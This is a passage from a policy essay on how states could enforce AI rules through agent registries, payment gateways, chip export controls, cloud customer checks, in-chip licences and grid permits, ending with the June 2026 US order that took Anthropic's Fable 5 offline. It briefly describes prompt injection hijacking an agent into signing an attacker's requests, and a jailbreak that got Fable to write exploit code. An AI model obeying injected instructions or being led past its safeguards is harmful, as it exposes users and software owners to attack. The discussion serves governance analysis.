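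Suspending an AI service's registration would not cut off every user. A duty on commercial buyers does not cover someone who uses a free chatbot at home, and Hadfield does not settle whether a business should have to check an open-weight model that it downloads for its own internal work. Suspension also deprives buyers of the service, as closing the market does, but the state could limit the damage by revoking permission for only some uses, such as payments.

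Hadfield's main concern about agents is who is responsible for what they do. Someone cheated by an agent needs to know whom to sue. Companies already have to register an address for legal papers, so a claimant doesn't have to track down the shareholders. An agent register would similarly link each agent to a responsible person or company. If a legislature let agents own property and make contracts in their own name, the register would have to record their assets too.

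### China's agent identities and other working parts

China has gone furthest, and Hadfield notes that it already registers algorithms and chatbots. In May 2026, three government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The guidelines cover registration platforms, digital identities for agents and declarations of what an agent can do (Geopolitechs has a summary). In June, the country's standards body released seven technical standards for connecting agents to one another.

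*AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), from China's industry ministry (MIIT), describes a process that closely resembles the tax example. A registration service verifies an agent, opens an account for it, gives it a unique identity code and issues its credentials. The service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the credentials. Two agents must confirm each other's identity before they interact.

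For now, these standards are guidance. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that registrars had issued a little over 2,000 codes to agents in key industries by late July. The standards body plans to make the identity-code parts mandatory after pilot tests. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) warns European companies that every agent operating in China may then need a code. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for agent identifiers, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the plan does not specify how an agent would prove its authority to act for a user.

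Phones may get compulsory codes sooner. On 6 November the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with a preinstalled agent. The technology site ITHome reports that agents on these devices should carry a unique identity code based on the new standards. ITHome explains, in writing about a similar plan for robots, that a voluntary standard becomes binding in practice once a regulation cites it.

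The notice builds on an existing requirement that manufacturers obtain a network-access licence for their phones. The first phone with a built-in agent got one in late August 2026 and four more followed on 29 September, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026). Manufacturers must now test the agent with the device before they receive the licence. They must also send the ministry a plan before they upgrade an agent online, and can offer the upgrade as a regular service only after an expert review. These rules give the state control over new versions as well as new products, though the process may be slow for a technology that developers update every few weeks.

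From March 2027 China will also have rules for a national digital identity system in which people, organisations and devices can register voluntarily. The rules encourage linking the system to the digital yuan, tax, customs and public procurement, and using it to identify AI agents (ITHome). If registration became compulsory for agents, an official could cut an agent off from all these services by revoking its identity.

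India provides better evidence that a national gateway can handle heavy traffic. Its payment network, UPI, processed about 20 billion payments in August 2025, or some 650 million a day. Google's payment app runs on UPI and follows its rules because Indians use UPI to pay each other. UPI checks payments rather than AI models, but an agent gateway would do similar work.

Developers also control access to their own services. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it offers its services and refuses all others by default. In 2024 it tightened enforcement against users in places that were already off the list, including China and Russia, according to the newsletter okhodjaev. A host state could require developers to add the state's conditions to these controls. But the controls mainly sort users by location, and in June 2026 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time. Enforcing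 a rule that depends on who the user is would require a digital identity system.

### What the gateway can afford to check

Some rules are easy to write as code. If an agent may not spend more than €1,000 without its user's confirmation, the gateway can read the amount and refuse any larger payment that lacks the user's signature. García-Herrero and Dutta call this "policy as code". Chinese companies are interested in it too. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and 17 other organisations promised in November to develop ways of building rules into agents, according to ITHome's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*. A rule against manipulating vulnerable customers is harder to code because no field in a request shows whether the agent broke it, so a person or a program has to read what the agent wrote.

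These two kinds of check need vastly different amounts of computing power. Suppose a country's AI services send the gateway a billion requests a day, and a processor takes 0.1 milliseconds to check one signature. Checking one signature per request would take 100,000 seconds of processor time a day, or about 28 hours. Checking two per request, with ten times the average capacity for busy moments, would take about 23 processor cores, which fit in one server. If each log entry takes a kilobyte, the logs would grow by a terabyte a day, which is cheap to store.

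Now suppose that an AI model reads 1,000 tokens of each request, about 750 English words. That makes a trillion tokens a day.

| Check on a billion requests a day | Amount of work | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| One signature on every request | 28 processor-hours | about $1.40, at 5 cents per processor-hour |
| Content of every request, cheap model | 1 trillion tokens | $100,000, at $0.10 per million tokens |
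| Content of every request, better model | 1 trillion tokens | $2 million, at $2 per million tokens |
| Content of 1% of requests, better model | 10 billion tokens | $20,000 |

Over a year, the cheap model would cost $36.5 million, most of the EU AI Office's initial budget. The better one would cost $730 million. At 40% utilisation, a state using its own chips would need roughly 600 H100s for a model with 10 billion active parameters and about 12,000 for one with 200 billion, which is more than the US government's Lux machine could supply.

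A state with little compute can check permission for every request but the content of only a sample. Sampling works quite well against a service that breaks the rules regularly. If a service makes a million requests a day and 100 of them break a rule, a 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of the 100 in a day, and a 95% chance of including at least one bad request within three days. The model reading the sample must also recognise the breach. After three days, about 297 of the 300 bad requests have gone through unread. The state can use the sample to decide whose credential to revoke, but can't rely on sampling to stop a particular harmful act.

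### What the state can withhold

A state can use an interface to enforce its rules only if AI companies want something that is available through it. The state controls its own services most directly, so it can refuse tax returns, permit applications and procurement bids from AI agents without a credential. It can also refuse access to official data such as land records or company accounts, although a developer may be able to buy a copy from somebody else.

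Payments matter to many more developers. Banks and card companies need licences, and the state can order them to reject payments from agents without a valid credential. The state can also make registration a condition of lawful sale and enforce it through Hadfield's duty on buyers. A foreign developer that gives away a chatbot and wants none of these things has no reason to register.

Chinese app companies have shown that a gatekeeper can change how an agent works. WeChat, Alipay and Meituan blocked the first phone built around ByteDance's Doubao agent, which operated other companies' apps by reading the screen. The phone's successor uses standard interfaces for major payment and social apps, according to OhmyNews' *'폰 따로, 에이전트 따로' vs '폰이 곧 에이전트'*. The companies succeeded without help from a state, because a phone agent that can't make payments or send messages is of little use.

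### What it never sees

The new Doubao phone still reads the screen in apps that have no such interface. An agent that does this with its user's own password looks much like a person to the service. The state can make this harder for important actions by requiring the user to confirm them on a separate device. China's November notice tells app stores to have developers sign a declaration stating whether agents may use their apps. An agent may not force access to an app without that consent, but no one can enforce the ban until the service detects the agent.

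A model running on a laptop can write malicious code or a fraudulent letter without contacting any gateway. A developer's internal use of its models would also bypass the gateway, and some laws do not cover that use either.

Intermediaries can also hide the model. A travel company abroad might use an unregistered agent to plan a resident's holiday and then send an ordinary booking, so the gateway identifies only the travel company. A local firm could also forward a foreign agent's requests under its own credential. The state can hold the local firm responsible for everything it sends, but it would still need an informant or an inspection to learn where the requests came from.

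### Surveillance, security and outages

A log of every agent's requests could show which residents sought medical treatment, missed a loan payment or consulted a lawyer. Reading the content of even 1% of requests would mean opening 10 million a day. The state could reduce the intrusion by logging only the credential and the type of action, and deleting entries after a few weeks. China's new identity rules bar services from using verification data for profiling or targeted marketing. According to ITHome, this ban applies to the organisations that use the identity system, so it is unclear what the authorities themselves may do with the data.

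Letting banks and public offices check credentials themselves protects privacy better, because the state never receives a central record of who did what. But the authority then can't sample the traffic and has to ask each bank or office for its records when it investigates.

A request with valid credentials may also come from an attacker. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* lists credential theft and prompt injection among the risks that researchers have found in open-source agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. The hijacked agent then signs the attacker's request with its real key, and the gateway lets it through. Spending limits, credentials that expire within hours and human confirmation of large payments would reduce the damage.

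It would be much worse if someone stole the key the state uses to sign credentials, because the thief could then create as many credentials as they liked. Something similar happened in the Netherlands in 2011, when a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued security certificates for websites, and created hundreds of false ones. The Dutch government also relied on DigiNotar's certificates and had to replace them quickly. Keeping the main key offline and splitting control of it among several people makes such a theft harder, but a state that can't protect the key would be safer without a gateway.

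If every request passes through one gateway, an outage stops them all. At a billion requests a day, an hour's outage would stop about 42 million. The state could let everything through unchecked during an outage, but that would give attackers a reason to cause one. A more sensible rule would depend on the type of action, so that an agent could still look up a bus timetable but couldn't move money.

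Distributed checks also let banks keep working through a short outage, if each bank stores a copy of the revocation list and refreshes it hourly. But an agent whose credential the state has just revoked may then continue making payments for up to an hour.

Revoking a model's credential can also interrupt services, even when the gateway is working. García-Herrero and Dutta therefore want the gateway to be able to send sensitive work to another approved model, and they want states to pool enough computing power to run one. A state that provided a fallback only for its hospitals, courts and tax office would need far fewer chips than one that replaced a chatbot for the whole population, but it would have to install and test the substitute before revoking a credential.

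## Acting through chip makers, cloud companies and power suppliers

An authority that can't make a developer obey may be able to give orders to a company the developer depends on. This approach can also cover models that never contact a state gateway, because even a model used only inside a company needs chips and electricity.

### Why suppliers are easier to bind

Regulators have few suppliers to deal with. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Suppliers also have assets they can't move. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the state where it stands can always seize it, close it or tax it.

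A supplier can also stop delivering, which hurts even a company that already owns millions of chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that data centres replace their servers every three to six years. Competitors also keep buying in the meantime. If the world's computing power triples in a year, as it roughly did in 2025, the share of a developer that adds nothing falls to a third of what it was, and to a ninth after a second such year.

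*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how states use such suppliers. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can cut rivals off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions. In AI, a state can collect information from a cloud company's billing records and cut off a rival by refusing chip export licences.

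Farrell and Newman add that a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub.

### Which developers depend on whom

OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. xAI owned most of the chips it used before SpaceX took it over, although outside investors co-own some of its data centres. Google designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centres.

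| Developer | Main source of computing power | Suppliers closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Rented | Amazon, Google |
| SpaceXAI | Mostly its own data centres | Nvidia, power companies |
| Meta | Its own data centres, some rented | Nvidia, Google, CoreWeave |
| Google | Its own chips and data centres | TSMC, power companies |

None of these companies manufactures its own advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's best chips, and it prints the most advanced of them with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. A state that controlled either TSMC or ASML could therefore pressure every developer in the table.

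Pressure applied through a supplier is slower and less precise the further that supplier is from the developer. If Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave switched off the servers OpenAI uses, ChatGPT would stop the same day and Google's chatbot would keep running. If ASML stopped selling to TSMC, TSMC's factories would continue with the machines they have, and the eventual chip shortage would hit all AI developers as well as makers of phones and laptops. An authority that wants to punish one company for one breach needs a supplier close to that company, and Google has the fewest such suppliers.

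Microsoft has far more property and customers in Europe than OpenAI does, so a European authority can put more pressure on it. But an order to cut off OpenAI would be easiest to enforce on Microsoft's machines in Europe, and OpenAI could serve Europeans from machines elsewhere. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, so a cloud company that cut off a developer it had invested in could lose a customer and part of its investment.

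### Chip export licences

Exporters must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, for a licence to send advanced AI chips to controlled destinations. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which gives the US government some control over what TSMC delivers.

Until November 2026, exporters needed licences to ship chips to about 40 countries, and to any company, wherever it operated, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). An interim rule in force since 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere. Shipments to these five countries are exempt if the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports them (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues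 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that the government had never enforced.

A state that supplies chips could enforce AI rules through the conditions it attaches to export licences. In January 2026 the United States began to review some applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen the people who will use the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users from eight places, including China and Russia, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A licence could also require the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities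 or report accidents. But the present system is designed to limit China's computing power, and it gives nobody much leverage over OpenAI or Google, which get most of their chips inside the United States.

Congress may soon tighten the controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was necessary had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the Match Act, covers the chipmaking machines that companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell to China. Under it, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply US controls to the foreign companies. None of the three bills was law in early December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every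 year for half a century, although Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in November that this year's faced an uncertain future.

Export licences fail if chips still reach the buyers they are meant to exclude. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

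Licences can also become less effective over time. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that Congress put commercial satellites under arms export rules in 1998, and that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same for chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier. But China had its own reasons for wanting a domestic supplier, so American controls can't explain all of this growth. Huawei's sales also don't show that Chinese developers have as much computing power as they would have had with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

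Suppliers may also fight the controls, since they lose the sales. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful lobbying effort against a provision that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

To bill its customers, a cloud company has to know who rents its chips, how many and for how long. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the New York and California laws, takes about 70 million hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation. At $3 an hour, that would cost more than $200 million. An authority could require cloud companies to report customers who approach such a threshold, and the companies could do so without looking at customers' data or code.

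The bill doesn't show whether the customer spent those hours on one training run, on many small ones or on answering users' questions. Software can help distinguish these uses by analysing patterns in power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who are trying to hide what they do.

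The United States nearly made such checks a general requirement. A 2023 executive order called for cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

The November 2026 rule brings back customer checks through export law. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or another listed country. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold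 is therefore about 750 H100s, less than a tenth of the US government's Lux machine. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same H100 figure, citing TechCrunch.

Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the centre won't explain its checks, the law presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American permission if it later starts using its chips for a restricted customer. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, with an exception for systems that recommend products or posts.

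The legal basis for US controls is still the chip. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license the rental of computing power itself, but the bill was not law by late November (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Under the act, the department could in principle restrict a foreign developer's access to rented chips until the developer met some safety condition, but only if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

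Other states can at least demand reports from data centres in their territory. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia would then know how much computing power it hosts, but little about what the customers do with it.

Each cloud company sees only its own customers, so an authority also needs a way to combine their reports. The checks have little effect on Google or SpaceXAI, which mostly use their own data centres.

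### Checking where a chip is

Export controls apply to a place or a customer, but the seller no longer knows where a chip is after it leaves the warehouse. A location check lets the seller or an authority test where the chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres from the server.

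An exporter that has sold a chip to a customer in Singapore could check the chip's location by timing its response to a server there. A response within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow response proves much less, since ordinary network traffic can also cause a delay. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari thinks the software version could be ready soon, but a tamper-resistant hardware version needs more research.

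The Chip Security Act, the third of the bills attached to the defence bill, would require these or similar checks on advanced chips that leave the United States. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, and would allow periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of location signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly argues that inspections should happen at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do.

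The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. Nvidia has since announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits, which supports Foster's account.

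A location check would help a state keep a register of the chips on its territory, and so find a data centre that a developer had left off its list. An inspector couldn't use it to find out what a chip is running. The American bill also covers only chips sent abroad, so it would provide no new information about data centres in Texas.

### Licences and off-switches inside chips

Some researchers want to build enforcement into the chip. The chip would hold a digital licence that an authority renews every few weeks or months. If the authority withheld renewal, the chip would slow down or stop. In a scheme from the RAND research institute, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal speed. Part of this idea is already in commercial use, since Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

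Another design spreads thousands of small switches across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ten thousand switches of up to 40,000 transistors each would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small switches leave enough room for protection against tampering. A third design seals the AI chip in a case with a separate processor that monitors what goes in and out.

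No government requires any of this, and none of it is ready. Ansari's review sorts the main mechanisms as follows.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Export controls, cloud billing records, cutting off a cloud customer, power monitoring, site inspections |
| Needs engineering work | Identity checks across cloud companies, location checks by software, chip registers |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, proof of what training a chip did, off-switches, licences enforced by the chip |
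| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several parties sign, limits inside chips on how many can work together |

The ratings are based on published work, so they could be wrong about unpublished projects inside chip companies. But the mechanisms that would give an authority the most control are clearly further from being ready than those that would only let it monitor what is happening. One estimate in the review is that counters and other controls built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. A programme that started at the end of 2026 would then take effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

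The second wait might be shorter. If the world's computing power kept tripling every year and all new chips had the control, older chips would make up only a ninth of the total after two years. That would still be enough to train large models, so an authority would have to keep monitoring the older chips by other means.

As with a state gateway, an error or a stolen key could do great harm. It could shut down hospitals' AI systems along with a developer's. Ansari argues that the protection against tampering need not be perfect, but that it should make cheating cost a company more than complying and leave traces that inspectors can find if a state tampers with its own chips.

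### Making new chips conditional on oversight

Belfield proposes using these controls on developers in every country, including the United States. Governments would let a company accumulate the chips it needs for the largest training runs only if it agreed to give notice before a large run, protect its models against theft and let independent evaluators test them. A company that refused could stay in business but would lack the chips to keep up with its competitors.

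The proposal is well suited to the developers most resistant to regulation, which earn little in the host state and so have little to fear from a fine or a closed market, but still need chips. It also covers models that developers use only internally. The authority would not need to make a drastic threat, since it could hold back the next chip delivery for three months.

Belfield's proposal would need new law in the United States, because export controls don't apply when Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Texas. Google would be the hardest case because it designs its own chips and could rely on its existing stock for longer than anyone else. The condition would have to apply when TSMC delivers Google's chips or when Google puts them to use. A rule that restricts only new chips favours companies that already have many, and Ansari reports warnings that such controls could entrench the largest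 firms.

The leverage would also shrink if developers found ways to train excellent models with far fewer chips. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme assumes the best models will keep needing more and more computing power.

### Power and land

The state that grants a data centre its planning permission and grid connection can set conditions, and companies will accept a good deal for an early date. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its lifetime:

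- A three-month delay costs $178 million.
- Doubled electricity prices cost $441 million.
- A one-year delay costs about $550 million.

If the cost rises steadily between the two delay figures, a nine-month delay would cost about $426 million, nearly as much as a doubling of electricity prices. The model is based mostly on public data and many contestable assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact sums. If the cost is proportional to a data centre's size, a one-gigawatt centre would lose about $460 million for each month of delay. That is more than the maximum EU fine for OpenAI, which would be $393 million based on its 2025 turnover.

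A state could therefore offer a fast grid connection to companies that accept its AI rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend fast-track reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy, and a legislature could add conditions about inspections or accident reports. It would probably have to add them explicitly, because a grid operator normally decides whether the network can carry the load, and a court might overturn a refusal that was based on how the customer's chatbot behaves.

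These powers affect only new capacity. A pause on grid approvals, such as the one in Texas in 2026, delays data centres that are waiting to connect, but those already running keep their supply. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off very large users in an emergency, but its purpose is to prevent blackouts, and only users that connect after 2025 must have the necessary equipment. Switching off a working data centre to enforce an AI rule would need a separate legal power and would also stop the work of every other customer in the building.

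Some companies generate power on site. For example, SpaceXAI's Colossus in Tennessee uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. On-site power can bring a data centre into service a year or more sooner than a grid connection would, but turbines are scarce, and the owner usually needs permits for the site and its emissions.

Companies can also build in another country. A typical project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates, but 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Germany has little to gain from threatening a delay, because developers already expect one. A promise to connect them to the grid a year sooner would be worth far more to them, and Germany could ask for something in return.

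### A few states hold the levers

One objection to these tools is that they would put most countries under the control of a few. The United States dominates chip design, Taiwan manufactures the best chips and the Netherlands has ASML. If a country imports its chips, another government could slow its hospitals' computers during a trade dispute. There are grounds for this fear. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door. Nvidia denied that they did. US partners and allies had also protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers. The November rule includes a warning that if countries tolerate evasion, Washington may restrict their imports.

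One reply is to share control of the switch. Chips might need approval from a majority of a fixed group of governments to start a very large training run, or several states might have to agree before chips could be disabled. Ansari reports that nobody has designed such a system in detail. Its founders would have to decide which governments belong to the group and what happens when one doesn't answer. The United States would also have to share a power it could keep for itself, and it has little reason to do so unless importing countries refuse to buy chips on any other terms.

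Importing countries could also gain leverage by hosting computing power that developers need. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the position of oil exporters, and suggest that countries hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could do developers real harm if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. The EU has less than 5%. Losing access to that might worry a company short of chips, but European customers rely on the same data centres and would suffer first.

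A third reply is that abuse of this power limits itself, because customers who fear being cut off look for other suppliers. This is partly true, but building a rival to TSMC takes years, and a country that has lost access can't wait that long. If customers do switch, a safety authority also has less to withhold.

For most host states, the practical course is to ask a supplier state for help. For example, a small country that wants to delay a developer's next shipment of chips over an unreported accident must persuade the US government to act against an American company, even if the accident harmed no Americans.

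## Orders from the home government, and whether a developer could refuse

Persuading Washington could be worth the effort for a small country, because the US government can give an American developer orders that no host state could enforce. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models off the market in an evening.

### The June 2026 order

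On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners that use it to defend software against attack. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine a model for up to a month before launch, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

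On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that called Fable about once a minute that evening, and he got the first error at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

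Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the order was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. He wouldn't say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

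Anthropic obeyed the directive and objected to it on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It argued that other companies' models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

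The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported bypass, which also blocks more harmless requests than before. It had also made four commitments, which it lists in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

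- to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, before broad release;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and joint research;
- to work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Like the EU's rules on access, the third commitment lets officials run tests on the developer's own chips.

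Much of what the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals and threatened penalties | Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg saw |
| Fable went offline the same evening | Willison's log |
| A report by Amazon researchers led to the order | Anthropic; press reports also mention a warning from an American company |
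| The government at first gave only verbal evidence | Anthropic alone |
| At least eight other models could write the same exploit | Anthropic alone |
| The new filter stops the bypass in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
| Government testers called the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic alone, reporting the testers' view |

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order blocked something attackers could already get elsewhere. But a trick that exposed an easy vulnerability might also have worked on harder ones, and the government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

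### Doubtful legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to chip firms, according to Just Security. Applying one to a chatbot was new, and several lawyers doubt that this use was valid.

Their main doubt is whether using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But someone who uses Fable only sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced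 AI Models* (2026). If the department already had this power, there would be little need for the Remote Access Security Act, which is still before Congress.

The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The same export rules exempt object code from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

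The scope of the order is also hard to justify. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet he barred Canadians and Britons too. He also relied on a statute about emerging technologies that requires an interagency process and public notice. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed those steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary.

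On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Anthropic could also have sued, but while the case was pending it would have had to keep the models offline or risk prosecution. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. A legally weak order can therefore work if obeying it harms the company less than fighting it.

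### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

Anthropic did refuse the government in a dispute that began earlier. It held a $200 million contract with the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic rejected the department's demand for the right to "all lawful use" of its Claude models and would not allow the military to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

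In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. His department gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems and barred contractors from using those products in Pentagon work. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this label.

Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation. The statute behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and in her view a supplier that openly enforced its contract terms did not fit that description. She also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it.

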